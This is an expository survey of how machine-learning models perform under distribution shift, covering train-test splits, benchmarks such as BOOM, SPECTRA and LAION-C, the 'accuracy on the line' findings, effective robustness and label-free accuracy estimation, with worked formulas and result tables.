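Drug researchers often split molecules into training and test sets by scaffold, the core structure that related molecules share. The two sets may differ less than this suggests. *Drug Discovery under Covariate Shift with Domain-Informed Prior Distributions over Functions* (2023) used maximum mean discrepancy to measure the shift between training and test sets for several splits. With one way of describing molecules, the shift was 0.00 for a random split, 0.08 for a scaffold split and 0.34 for a split that used clustering to make the shift as large as possible.

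A small shift may explain why some models lose little accuracy. *Feature Space Selection and Heterogeneous Effect Estimation for Blood-Brain Barrier Permeability* (2026) predicts whether molecules can pass from the blood into the brain. Its best model's AUROC fell only from 97.2% on a random split to an average of 95.9% over 200 scaffold splits.

Researchers can instead set a minimum distance. *MassSpecGym* (2024), a benchmark for identifying molecules from laboratory measurements, groups molecules so that any two in different parts of the data are at least ten bond changes apart. *MSAlign* (2026) checks such a split by dividing the measured distance between training and test data by the distance for a random split. In its plot, the MassSpecGym test set forms a separate cluster far from the training data.

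### Extreme values

Another way to force extrapolation is to withhold extreme answers instead of unusual inputs. In *BOOM*, Antoniuk, Zaman and colleagues (2025) did this for ten properties of small molecules. For each property, they estimated how common every value was and withheld the molecules with the rarest values. The resulting OOD test set contained 10% of the 133,886 molecules for eight properties, and 1,000 of the 10,206 molecules for the other two. They drew the ID test set at random from the remaining molecules.

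The rarest values are usually the highest and lowest. But if a property has two common ranges with a gap between them, this method can also withhold values in the gap, and predicting those is interpolation.

None of the 15 models that Antoniuk and colleagues tested did well on all ten properties. The best model's average OOD error was three times its ID error. The table shows R² for GotenNet, a network that uses the 3D positions of atoms and did best on seven of the ten OOD tests. The OOD figure averages separate scores for unusually low and unusually high values.

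| Property | ID | OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Heat capacity | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Density | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Polarizability | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| Dipole moment | 0.93 | 0.11 |
| Gap between electron energy levels | 0.98 | 0.03 |

Antoniuk and colleagues plotted predicted values against true ones, and the models that failed usually produced an S-shaped curve. The predictions followed the true values through the middle of the range and flattened at both ends. These models often distinguished unusual molecules from ordinary ones, but they did not predict values much beyond those in the training data.

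Some of this error comes from missing information rather than unfamiliarity. If a model's inputs lack information that affects the answer, its best prediction for an extreme molecule will be closer to the average, even if it has trained on extreme molecules. An experiment by Antoniuk and colleagues helps separate the two causes. They added some of the extreme molecules to the training data of Chemprop, a network that represents molecules as atoms and bonds, and its error on the other extreme molecules fell for seven of eight properties. The exception was dipole moment, probably because it depends on the molecule's three-dimensional shape, which Chemprop's input does not include.

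Pretraining on large collections of molecules reduced the ID error of three language-model-style networks by 12% to 35%, but their OOD error hardly changed. Pretraining Chemprop on a different property of the same molecules helped only when that property was strongly correlated with the target property. When the correlation was below 0.35, this pretraining clearly increased the OOD error.

### Larger and smaller particles

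Polat, Serpedin and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can You Grow?*, tested extrapolation in size with a benchmark called RADII. A model receives a crystal's repeating unit, a radius and a list of atoms, and must arrange the atoms into a spherical nanoparticle. The training particles have radii from 8 to 28 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The interpolation test uses six radii within that range, from 11 to 21 ångströms, that were left out of training. The extrapolation test uses radii of 6, 7, 29 and 30 ångströms.

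For three of the five models, the average error in atom positions was 12% to 13% higher in the extrapolation test. But the average particle radius was also 12.5% larger, at 18 ångströms instead of 16. Polat and colleagues found that these models' errors grew roughly in proportion to the radius, so the increase seems to be due to particle size and not to any extra difficulty outside the training range.

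The models were also inaccurate within the training range. Placing every atom at the centre of the sphere would give an error of √(3/5) times the radius, or 12.4 ångströms on average in the interpolation test. FlowMM was only slightly better, with an error of 11.6 ångströms, and ADiT's error was 7.2. The other two models, DiffCSP and MatterGen, had errors of thousands of ångströms at every size. DiffCSP is another failing model that looks stable, because its error was 13% lower outside the training range than inside it.

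Other measures gave different results. FlowMM's error in the distances between neighbouring atoms rose by 33% outside the training range, while ADiT's rose by 1%. The tests use particles cut from perfect crystals, without the shifts in surface atoms that would occur in real particles.

### Reducing the overlap step by step

A single split gives only one point on a scale that runs from heavy overlap to none. Ektefaie, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating generalizability of artificial intelligence models for molecular datasets*, introduced SPECTRA, a method for making a whole series of splits. It works as follows:

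1. The researcher decides what makes two samples similar. For proteins, this might mean that more than 30% of their aligned sequences match. For variants of one gene, it might mean that they share a mutation.
2. The program draws a graph with a link between every two similar samples.
3. It goes through the samples in random order. Each time it keeps one, it deletes each linked sample with a probability called the spectral parameter.
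4. It divides the remaining samples into 80% for training and 20% for testing.

Suppose A is similar to B, B to C, and C to D. If the parameter is 1 and the program starts with B, it deletes A and C and keeps B and D, which are not similar to each other. If the parameter is 0, it deletes nothing and the result is an ordinary random split. Ektefaie and colleagues raise the parameter from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and make three splits at each step. They train and test the model on every split, plot performance against the parameter, and use the area under the curve as an overall score.

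They also measured the overlap in existing benchmarks, meaning the share of test samples similar to at least one training sample. A benchmark that withholds whole families of proteins still had an overlap of 97%. When it withheld superfamilies, which are broader groups, the overlap was 71%, and the accuracy of two kinds of network fell by half. A drug-binding benchmark split by date had an overlap of 76%.

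Performance generally fell as the overlap decreased, but by very different amounts. In predicting whether tuberculosis bacteria resist the antibiotic rifampicin, logistic regression, a simple statistical model, fell from an AUROC above 90% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. A convolutional network and ESM2, a language model for proteins, stayed above 70%. Most resistance comes from a few common mutations, and the rest from many rare ones. A model that mainly learns which common mutations matter will do well on a random split, but will have learned little that helps when the test set contains only new mutations.

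The curve depends on how the researcher defines similarity. For rifampicin, the convolutional network's results varied a lot between splits with the same parameter, partly because the training and test mutations sometimes lay in different parts of the gene region, a difference the chosen definition ignored. The program also deletes more samples as the parameter rises, so part of a decline may come from less training data.

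Even the definition of overlap can vary. *Controllable Sequence Editing for Biological and Clinical Trajectories* (2025), which applies SPECTRA to patient records, defines it as the share of training samples that resemble any test sample. If one of 80 training samples resembles all 20 test samples and the other 79 resemble none, the overlap is 1.25% by this definition but 100% by SPECTRA's original one, which uses the share of test samples that resemble any training sample.

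A pretrained model may also have learned from data similar to the test set before these splits were made. Across five tasks, Ektefaie and colleagues found a correlation of 0.9 between ESM2's overall score on a task and how similar the task's data was to the model's pretraining data. But they scored three tasks by AUROC, where guessing gives 0.5, and the other two by rank correlation, where guessing gives 0. The different scales could explain part of the correlation.

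### Sketches on the web

The same problem arises for image models trained on far larger datasets from the web. CLIP is unusually accurate on sketches and paintings of ImageNet classes, but its training data include many such images. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) examined LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million captioned web images used to train versions of CLIP. They found that it contains near duplicates of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, while ImageNet's own training set contains near duplicates of 0.04% of them.

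CLIP was also more accurate on sketches that resembled its training images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured similarity by the angle between embeddings, with 1 meaning that they point in the same direction. CLIP correctly labelled 69% of sketches when the similarity to the closest training image was near 1, but only 35% when it was 0.38. This difference does not prove that the similar images caused the higher accuracy, since common objects may be both easier to recognise and more frequent on the web.

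To test the cause directly, they removed similar images from the training data and retrained CLIP from scratch. For each test image, they found the closest photograph in ImageNet's training set and removed every web image that was closer than that. For example, if the ImageNet photograph closest to a sketch of a dog had a similarity of 0.6 to it, they removed all web images with a similarity above 0.6 to that sketch. The closest remaining web image was then about as far from the sketch as the closest ImageNet photograph. To reduce the computation needed for repeated training, they started from a version of the web collection with about 200 million images, from which they had removed duplicates and near-duplicates.

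Accuracy fell on some test sets, but CLIP's overall performance remained high, so its success on sketches and paintings does not come mainly from the training images most like the test sets.

The experiment does not show that CLIP can recognise sketches without having seen any. The procedure controls the distance to the closest training image, but not how many images are only slightly farther away. ImageNet might have one image at a similarity of 0.6 to a test sketch of a dog, while the reduced web collection has thousands at 0.59, many of them sketches of other dogs. The similarity measure also comes from another version of CLIP, which may miss some kinds of resemblance.

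A further result suggests that relevant training images still matter. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained CLIP on only the 100 million images, out of 200 million, that were closest to six ImageNet-based test sets. It did about as well on those tests as when trained on all 200 million.

### Distortions that are rare on the web

Researchers can also create test images that the web is unlikely to contain, instead of removing training images. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that ImageNet-C no longer works as an OOD test for web-trained models, because distortions it uses, such as blur, noise and compression, are common online. They made six stranger distortions. One rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, another breaks it into bent vertical lines, and the others add stickers, geometric shapes, digital glitches or a checkerboard of light and dark squares. Each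 distortion has five levels, and the task is to choose among 16 broad classes such as dog, boat and chair. There are 273 photographs per class, which gives about 131,000 test images.

Li, Klein and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence that LAION-C's images are farther from web data than ImageNet-C's are. They easily found web images that resemble ImageNet-C's corruptions. The Fréchet distance from LAION's images, measured with CLIP embeddings, was about 70 for LAION-C and 40 for ImageNet-C. Models also did much worse on LAION-C.

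The last point is weak evidence, because the distortions were chosen partly for being difficult, and the highest level was set so that either people or a standard image network could only guess. Stickers and shapes can also simply hide parts of an object. The Fréchet distances do not depend on difficulty, but they also reflect which objects the photographs show.

LAION-C's difficulty makes it better at separating models. Among nine models pretrained on a large LAION collection, the standard deviation of accuracy was about 27 percentage points on LAION-C and about 10 on other common OOD sets.

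Li, Klein and colleagues also tested 19 people in a laboratory, who saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to choose a class. The best models matched or beat the best participants. A model can therefore do well on these distortions even though they are rare on the web. However, the participants had little time to study each image, and the models' training data may have included parts of the distortions, such as collages and glitch art.

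## Does ordinary test accuracy predict accuracy under shift?

Ordinary test accuracy often predicts accuracy under shift. On many image datasets, models that are more accurate on ordinary held-out data are also more accurate on shifted data, and the relationship is regular enough to predict one accuracy from the other. This relationship can weaken or reverse when the shift affects features that some models use more than others. Ordinary test accuracy alone is not enough to tell which case applies, but unlabelled data from the new source can help.

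### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) measured the accuracy of more than 3,000 trained models on held-out data and on a shifted test set, then plotted one against the other. The models ranged from logistic regression and nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks.

Before fitting a line, they rescaled both accuracies with the probit function. The probit of an accuracy is the value z that has that share of a standard normal distribution below it, so 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. In the table, R² measures how closely the rescaled scores follow the line.

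| Training data | What changes in the test set | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | collection repeated (CIFAR-10.2) | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | photographs from ImageNet (CINIC-10) | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | collection repeated (ImageNet-V2) | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW, satellite images | later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| YCB-Objects, rendered objects | new background textures | 39 | 0.975 |
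| iWildCam, wildlife photographs | new cameras, pretrained models | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, wildlife photographs | new cameras, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10 and FMoW, training for longer, using more of the same data or changing a model's settings moved it along the line but hardly ever off it. The lines usually lie below the diagonal, so the models lose accuracy by a predictable amount. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, give the fitted line for neural networks on CIFAR-10.2 as

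probit(OOD accuracy) = 0.768 × probit(ID accuracy) − 0.287.

A network with 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 should therefore get about 83.5% on CIFAR-10.2, and one with 90% should get about 75.7%. These predictions are much more specific than the bound of Ben-David and colleagues, which only gives an upper limit on OOD error.

ID accuracy may not show which of two good models is more accurate OOD, even when R² is high. Suppose models typically lie about 1 point from the line. R² is 0.998 if their OOD accuracies have a standard deviation of 20 points, but 0.75 if the standard deviation is 2 points. Miller and colleagues tested models ranging from very weak to very strong, which helps make R² high. They conjecture that ordinary models stay within one percentage point of the line for shifts like ImageNet-V2. Even then, if two models are half a point apart on ImageNet, either could be more accurate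 on the new images.

The evidence for tabular data is thinner. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) tested up to nine pretrained models on three datasets. Models with a higher ID AUROC tended to have a higher OOD AUROC. On HELOC, a dataset for predicting whether borrowers will repay a loan, two versions of the TabICL model did best on the shifted data despite only moderate ID scores. But HELOC's ID test set has just 278 rows, and all the models' ID scores lay between about 0.70 and 0.74, so chance could easily have changed their order.

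### Deriving the line

A simple model shows how a straight line can arise. Suppose two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, are equally common. Inputs are normally distributed around μ for the first class and −μ for the second, with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier predicts the sign of the weighted sum θ·x.

The classifier is right when y(θ·x) is positive. This quantity has mean θ·μ and standard deviation σ‖θ‖, so

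ID accuracy = Φ(θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)).

If the shift multiplies the class means by a and the noise by g, then

OOD accuracy = Φ((a/g) × θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)).

Taking the probit of both accuracies gives

probit(OOD accuracy) = (a/g) × probit(ID accuracy).

The table applies this to two classifiers under a mild shift and a severe one.

| ID accuracy | Probit | OOD accuracy, a/g = 0.6 | OOD accuracy, a/g = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
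| 95% | 1.645 | 83.8% | 62.9% |
| 90% | 1.282 | 77.9% | 60.1% |

The better classifier stays ahead, but its lead is 5.9 points after the mild shift and only 2.8 after the severe one. A smaller lead takes more test images to detect. If the classifiers' errors are independent, the lead reaches twice its standard error with about 350 images after the mild shift and 2,400 after the severe one.

The classifiers keep the same ranking under shift because a/g is the same for all of them. This assumes that the shift weakens the class signal, relative to the noise, by the same proportion in every direction a classifier might use.

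Miller and colleagues relax this assumption slightly by letting the class means also move a distance b in a random direction. With probability at least 1 − δ, a classifier's probit then differs from the line by at most

(b/(gσ)) × √(2 log(2/δ)/d),

where d is the number of features. A random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to any given θ, so the extra movement hardly affects the classifier. With b = 0.5, g = σ = 1 and δ = 5%, the limit is 0.043 for 1,000 features and 0.0043 for 100,000. The two classifiers in the table are 0.22 apart on the probit scale after the mild shift and 0.07 apart after the severe one. With 1,000 features, deviations within the limit could therefore reverse their order after the severe shift but not after the mild one.

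The proof requires the random direction to be independent of the classifier. An adversary who picks the direction after seeing the classifier breaks this condition, and pretraining data that contains information about the shift can also break it.

The model shows why a line can appear, but it does not reproduce the lines found in real data. It predicts that a classifier with 50% accuracy stays at 50% under shift, so the predicted line has no offset, whereas the line for CIFAR-10.2 has an offset of −0.287. The model also has only two classes, while real tasks usually have more.

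### Noise, tumours and camera traps

The fit between ordinary test accuracy and accuracy under shift was among the weakest when the shift was Gaussian noise added to CIFAR-10 images. The noise is equally strong in every direction, unlike the variation in real images, so this kind of shift does not affect all classifiers in the same proportion.

For example, suppose classifier A uses a feature with class means of ±0.1645 and a standard deviation of 0.1, while classifier B uses one with class means of ±1.282 and a standard deviation of 1. Their ID accuracies are 95% and 90%. If the shift adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 to both features, A falls to 56.5% and B to 81.8%. If the noise instead has the same standard deviation as the feature it is added to, A falls to 87.8% and stays ahead of B, which again falls to 81.8%.

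Miller and colleagues tested the same idea on CIFAR-10. R² was 0.44 when the noise was equal in every direction and 0.93 when it had the same covariance as the images. They also found that the corruptions in ImageNet-C gave straighter lines than those in CIFAR-10-C, but did not establish why.

Camelyon17, a set of tissue images in which models look for tumours, was another exception. Its OOD images come from a hospital not in the training data. Among models with 95% ID accuracy, OOD accuracy ranged from about 50%, the level of random guessing, to 95%. R² was 0.40, and averaging each model over ten training runs left it almost unchanged at 0.39, so randomness between training runs does not explain the scatter.

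Two changes made the relationship stronger. Stopping training when accuracy on held-out ID data was best, with results again averaged over ten runs, raised R² to 0.77. Randomly varying the colours of training images, to imitate differences in how hospitals stain tissue, raised it to 0.77 without averaging and 0.95 with it. But the colour changes gave all the models fairly high ID accuracy, so the result may not hold for weaker ones.

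The OOD test set may also contain less independent information than its size suggests, because its 85,054 images come from only ten slides. To test the effect of having few original sources, Miller and colleagues made CIFAR test sets of 10,000 images by repeatedly altering a smaller number of photographs. The fit was poor when they started from one or two photographs per class and much better when they started from at least 100. Doing the same to the training images had much less effect.

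The relationship between ID and OOD accuracy also depends on how researchers measure ID accuracy. An early version of iWildCam put photographs from the same burst in both the training set and the ID test set. As a result, some models had similarly high ID scores but very different OOD scores. The relationship was much weaker than in a later version that split the photographs by date.

### Effective robustness

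If higher ID accuracy usually brings higher OOD accuracy, a method can do better on shifted data just by making a better ordinary classifier. Taori and colleagues therefore defined effective robustness as

ρ = OOD accuracy − β(ID accuracy),

where β(ID accuracy) is the OOD accuracy that the line for ordinary models predicts. With the mild shift above, the line predicts 77.9% for a model with 90% ID accuracy. If it actually scores 80%, its effective robustness is 2.1 points. A model with 95% ID accuracy that scores 82% on the same shifted data has an effective robustness of −1.8 points, even though it is the more accurate model on both sets.

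A model can also gain effective robustness by becoming less accurate. Suppose a two-class model with 95% ID accuracy and 83.8% OOD accuracy starts guessing at random on half of its inputs. Its ID accuracy falls to 72.5% and its OOD accuracy to 66.9%. The line predicts 64.0% OOD accuracy at 72.5% ID accuracy, so the model's effective robustness is now 2.9 points.

Taori and colleagues guard against this with a second measure, relative robustness, which is the change in OOD accuracy that a method causes. In the example it is −16.9 points. They say a useful method should raise both measures.

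"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. Few robustness methods raised accuracy on newly collected photographs above what ordinary test accuracy predicted, a gain called effective robustness. Training on much more data sometimes did, but the gains on sets such as ImageNet-V2 were small, at 2.1, 1.5 and 1.1 points for three of the best models. Another model, trained on 300 million extra images, had an effective robustness of −0.23 points.

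Removing images or whole classes from the ImageNet training data reduced models' accuracy but did not change their effective robustness on ImageNet-V2. More data of the same kind may therefore not be enough to improve effective robustness, and the larger collections may have helped because they were more diverse.

### Do gains on computed shifts carry over?

Researchers often test new methods on computed shifts because they are easy to make. Taori and colleagues checked whether models with high effective robustness on such shifts also had it on ImageNet-V2. Across models that used robustness methods or extra data, the correlation was 0.24 for image corruptions and −0.05 for adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes computed to make a model fail.

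Some of this weakness may come from ImageNet-V2 itself, because few models are far from its line, which leaves little effective robustness to predict. But comparisons with the other natural shifts led to similar conclusions. Some corruptions, such as changes in brightness, were better predictors than others, yet models trained on brightness changes improved little on new photographs.

ImageNet-R, which contains paintings and other renditions, was a partial exception. A model trained on computed image transformations had an effective robustness of 11.2 points. A model trained against adversarial attacks had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7 points. The largest value, 29.1 points, came from a model with extra training data.

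On one test of neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained models were more accurate on the hard frames than their low scores on the original frames would predict, by an average of 6.7 points (their effective robustness). They were still less accurate on the hard frames than ordinary models, with an average relative robustness of −8.5 points for the one type of network measured.

A test that poorly predicts which model will do best can still help predict which images a model will get wrong. In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took images that a model classified correctly and ranked them by the probability it gave the right class after computed corruptions. They then checked which images the model got wrong when photographed on a screen or as prints. Averaged over 44 models, the 20% of images with the lowest probabilities included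 67% of the failures under mild screen conditions and 45% under mild print conditions. Choosing images by the model's original confidence found 58% and 36%.

### CLIP and models with different training data

CLIP, which was trained on captioned web images, showed that a model could lie well above the line. Miller and colleagues tested two versions without training them on ImageNet. Both had about 60% accuracy on ImageNet and were clearly above the line on all seven natural ImageNet variants that the researchers plotted.

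The advantage was not universal. On CIFAR-10.2, CLIP was only slightly above the line. On the FMoW satellite images, CLIP with a newly trained final layer was close to the line. The web probably has many more pictures of cats and trucks than satellite photographs like those in FMoW.

Pretraining on ImageNet had equally varied effects. Pretrained models fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 or FMoW were more accurate on both ID and OOD data but stayed on the original line. On iWildCam, pretrained models followed a different line, possibly because ImageNet shows objects from many viewpoints. That variety could help with new camera positions but not with satellite images, which are all taken from directly overhead.

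Miller and colleagues also tested ImageNet models on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2 without any CIFAR training. Accuracy fell less from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.2 for these models than for models trained on CIFAR-10, but it still fell. Part of the usual drop therefore seems to come from fitting CIFAR-10 too closely, and part from the new images being harder for these networks.

Neither test set is really in-distribution for a web-trained model like CLIP, which also makes its effective robustness hard to interpret. Suppose an ImageNet model and a web-trained model both score 60% on ImageNet photographs, but on ordinary web images the ImageNet model scores 30% and the web-trained model scores 60%. Comparing only their ImageNet scores treats them as equally capable. If the web-trained model then does better on a shifted test set of web sketches, its advantage may just reflect its training data.

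Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, proposed predicting OOD accuracy from several ID test sets, which together cover the training data of all the models. With two sets, the measure becomes

ρ = OOD accuracy − β(accuracy on ImageNet, accuracy on web images).

By this measure, much of the apparent advantage of CLIP-like models disappeared. Their higher OOD accuracy is still useful, but it is less surprising when the prediction also uses their accuracy on web images. This adjustment requires a test set for each source of training data, which outsiders may be unable to build for a proprietary model.

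### When better ID accuracy means worse OOD accuracy

The relationship can reverse if some models rely more than others on a spurious feature. Suppose one feature is reliable and another is spurious, and in the training data both have class means of ±1 and a standard deviation of 1. A linear classifier gives the reliable feature a weight of 1 and the spurious one a weight of t. Its ID accuracy is Φ((1 + t)/√(1 + t²)). If the shift multiplies the spurious feature's means by s, its OOD accuracy is

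Φ((1 + st)/√(1 + t²)).

| Weight on the spurious feature, t | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy if the feature weakens slightly, s = 0.8 | OOD accuracy if it reverses, s = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.5 | 91.0% | 89.5% | 67.3% |
| 1 | 92.1% | 89.8% | 50.0% |

When the spurious feature's correlation with the label weakens slightly under shift, using the feature still helps, and in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy rise together. But when the correlation reverses, the classifier with the highest ID accuracy does no better than guessing on the OOD test set.

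In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney and colleagues (2022) found that models with higher ID performance sometimes had lower OOD performance on real data, including Camelyon17. They argued that earlier studies could have missed such cases by comparing too narrow a selection of models. For example, a study in which every classifier has t close to 1 cannot show that a classifier with t = 0 does better after the reversal. Choosing models by ID accuracy also discards classifiers with t = 0.

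This does not contradict the strong linear trends that Miller and colleagues found on other datasets, and they say that not all shifts produce such a trend. But their trends describe the models people usually train, and a researcher looking for unusually robust models may need to look beyond those.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, produced reversals by adding wrong labels to the training data. In one experiment, networks classified handwritten digits by whether they were below 5. The digit's colour was a spurious feature that predicted the label less well in the OOD test. All the networks fitted every training label, including the wrong ones. With few wrong labels, ID and OOD accuracy rose together, but with many, OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose.

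They repeated this with more than 400 models on FMoW satellite images, using a version in which the region of the world was a spurious feature and each label had a 50% chance of corruption:

| Training | Relationship between ID and OOD accuracy |
|---|---|
| Clean labels, fitted completely | positive |
| Noisy labels, fitted completely | negative |
| Noisy labels, not fitted completely | positive, but weaker |

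Their explanation involves nuisance features, which are unrelated to the correct answer. To fit a mislabeled image, a model can use some accidental detail of it. Each detail gets a small weight, which hardly matters on ID data. But if a shift changes many such features at once, their effects can add up and outweigh the evidence for the correct answer.

Sanyal and colleagues prove this for a linear classifier. In a simplified case, n nuisance features each have a weight w, and the shift moves each of them by an average of m against the direction of its weight, with a spread of σ. If C is the largest score that the classifier gives any positive input and nwm is at least C, the probability that the shift makes the classifier wrong on such an input is at least

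1 − exp(−n(m − C/(nw))² / (2σ²)).

For w = 0.1, m = 0.5, σ = 1 and C = 2, this is about 57% with 60 nuisance features and 99% with 100.

More training data may not improve OOD accuracy when some labels are wrong. If 1% of labels are wrong, a training set of 1,000 examples contains 10 mistakes for a model to memorise, and a set of 100,000 contains 1,000. In one linear simulation with wrong labels, larger training sets improved ID accuracy but reduced OOD accuracy.

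A 50% rate of label corruption is very high, and the reversal on FMoW required both noisy labels and models that fit their training data completely. Without added noise, FMoW models show a strong positive linear relationship between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under shift. Sanyal and colleagues argue that wrong labels are common in large datasets and that modern networks often fit their training data completely. How often the three conditions occur together at harmful levels is still unclear. A developer can reduce the risk by checking labels or by stopping training earlier, which also strengthened the relationship on Camelyon17.

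### Are benchmarks with a line misspecified?

Salaudeen and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that many popular benchmarks cannot show whether a model avoids spurious features. A benchmark can test this only if its shift makes reliance on those features harmful. Models that rely on them more would then do better on ID data and worse on OOD data, so ID and OOD accuracy should not have a strong positive correlation across models. Salaudeen and colleagues found such a correlation in most of the benchmarks they examined.

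In the table with the spurious feature, the classifier that ignores the feature comes last on both ID and OOD data when s = 0.8. Someone using that test would conclude that ignoring the feature is a mistake, even though ignoring it would prevent accuracy from collapsing when s = −1.

One reply to Salaudeen and colleagues' criticism is that many benchmarks have a different purpose. If hospitals differ in ways that leave a shortcut useful, a test with s = 0.8 is suitable for choosing a model to use in them, though it provides little evidence of how the model would perform in a hospital where the shortcut reverses. The criticism applies mainly when researchers use the benchmark as evidence that a method for removing spurious features does or doesn't work.

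Whether the results form a line also depends on the models tested, as well as on the data. Relying on a spurious feature could greatly reduce accuracy under a shift, and the results could still show a positive line if all the tested models rely on that feature equally. Researchers can check this by including models deliberately trained to use the feature less. A missing line doesn't prove that a benchmark tests spurious features, since a test set with too few independent images can also scatter the results.

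### Agreement on the line

Checking whether accuracy is on the line normally requires labels for the shifted data. Baek and colleagues found a way to check without labels, by measuring agreement, which is how often two models give the same answer. Agreement differs from accuracy because two models can agree on a wrong answer. Two models that are each 80% accurate could agree on anywhere from 60% to 100% of examples.

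Baek et al. (2022) measured how often pairs of neural networks made the same prediction, and plotted this agreement on OOD data against agreement on ID data, using the probit scale. When the networks' OOD and ID accuracies fell on a line, so did their agreement, and the two lines had nearly the same slope and offset. When accuracy did not fall on a line, neither did agreement.

| Shift | Accuracy: slope, offset | R² | Agreement: slope, offset | R² |
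|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.946, −0.309 | 0.997 | 0.972, −0.274 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768, −0.287 | 0.999 | 0.839, −0.226 | 0.996 |
| FMoW | 0.952, −0.163 | 0.998 | 0.954, −0.121 | 0.995 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.373, 0.046 | 0.263 | 0.381, 0.075 | 0.226 |

A developer with several networks and some unlabelled data can therefore fit the agreement line and use it to predict accuracy. For a network with 80% accuracy on ImageNet, the agreement line predicts 70.7% on ImageNet-V2, while the accuracy line gives 68.7%. On Camelyon17, agreement is scattered, so the developer would know not to trust such a prediction.

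Baek and colleagues report an average error of at most 2 percentage points when estimating accuracy under shift on datasets where agreement is on a line. CIFAR-10.2 was the only dataset with a strong fit where the slopes of the agreement and accuracy lines differed by more than chance could easily explain. Putting an ID accuracy of 95% directly into these lines gives an accuracy under shift of 87.6% from the agreement line and 83.5% from the accuracy line, so a strong agreement line does not guarantee an equally good estimate.

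The method also seems to work only for neural networks. Other models, such as random forests, can follow the same accuracy line, but their agreement lines have different slopes and offsets. Nobody has fully explained why neural networks differ.

### Estimating accuracy on near and far sets

Other methods estimate performance from a single model's output. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, compared ten such methods on 29 shifted test sets, using 1,444 trained models. For each test set, they calculated the rank correlation between the estimates and the models' true accuracies, and called a method effective if the correlation was above 0.7.

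The table shows the four estimators that did best overall. ATC learns a confidence threshold on ID data and counts how many OOD predictions exceed it. Neighbourhood invariance measures how often a model gives the same answer to altered copies of an input. COTT compares the predicted classes with the class frequencies in ID data. The last column covers all ten methods.

| Test set | Agreement | ATC | COTT | Neighbourhood invariance | Effective methods |
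|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 9 |
| NICO++ (new backgrounds) | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 9 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 5 |
| ObjectNet | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 5 |
| ImageNet-C, highest severity | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 4 |
| Camelyon17 | −0.64 | 0.30 | 0.67 | −0.51 | 2 |
| CelebA (blond men) | 0.16 | 0.39 | −0.83 | 0.03 | 0 |

Larger shifts sometimes made estimation harder. On ImageNet-C and a smaller version of it, the neighbourhood invariance estimator became less effective as the corruptions grew more severe, but Yu and colleagues examined this for only that estimator. They also describe NICO++ and ObjectNet as strongly shifted, yet nine methods were effective on NICO++ and five on ObjectNet. They suggest that NICO++ is easier because its backgrounds change a lot while the relationship between images and labels changes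 little.

A method can have a perfect rank correlation and still give inaccurate estimates. If it predicts 90%, 80% and 70% for models that score 50%, 40% and 30%, its rank correlation is 1. The benchmark also doesn't include ID accuracy among its ten methods. On ImageNet-V2, where ID and OOD accuracy have a strong linear relationship, ranking models by their ordinary ImageNet accuracy should work very well without any new images.

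An estimator can fail when a shift reverses a spurious feature, as in CelebA. The models learn to recognise blond hair from photographs in which most blond people are women and most men have black hair. The OOD test consists of 180 photographs of blond men. Models tend to classify these men as not blond with high confidence, so confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. COTT's correlation of −0.83 means that it ranked the models in almost the reverse order.

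Yu and colleagues checked whether the failure on CelebA came from testing on a single group. They tested five estimators separately on each of the seven classes in PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The average rank correlation was between 0.64 and 0.79, so the spurious link between hair colour and sex is a more likely cause of the failure.

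## Does robustness to a mild shift predict robustness to a larger one?

Robustness to a mild shift often roughly predicts which models will perform best under a larger shift of the same kind, but it doesn't reliably predict how far their accuracy will fall. The order of two models can reverse if they rely on different features and the larger shift damages one feature much more than the other. Predictions are less reliable when the larger shift is also of a different kind, or when the models are about equally good on ordinary data.

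### Ten levels of noise

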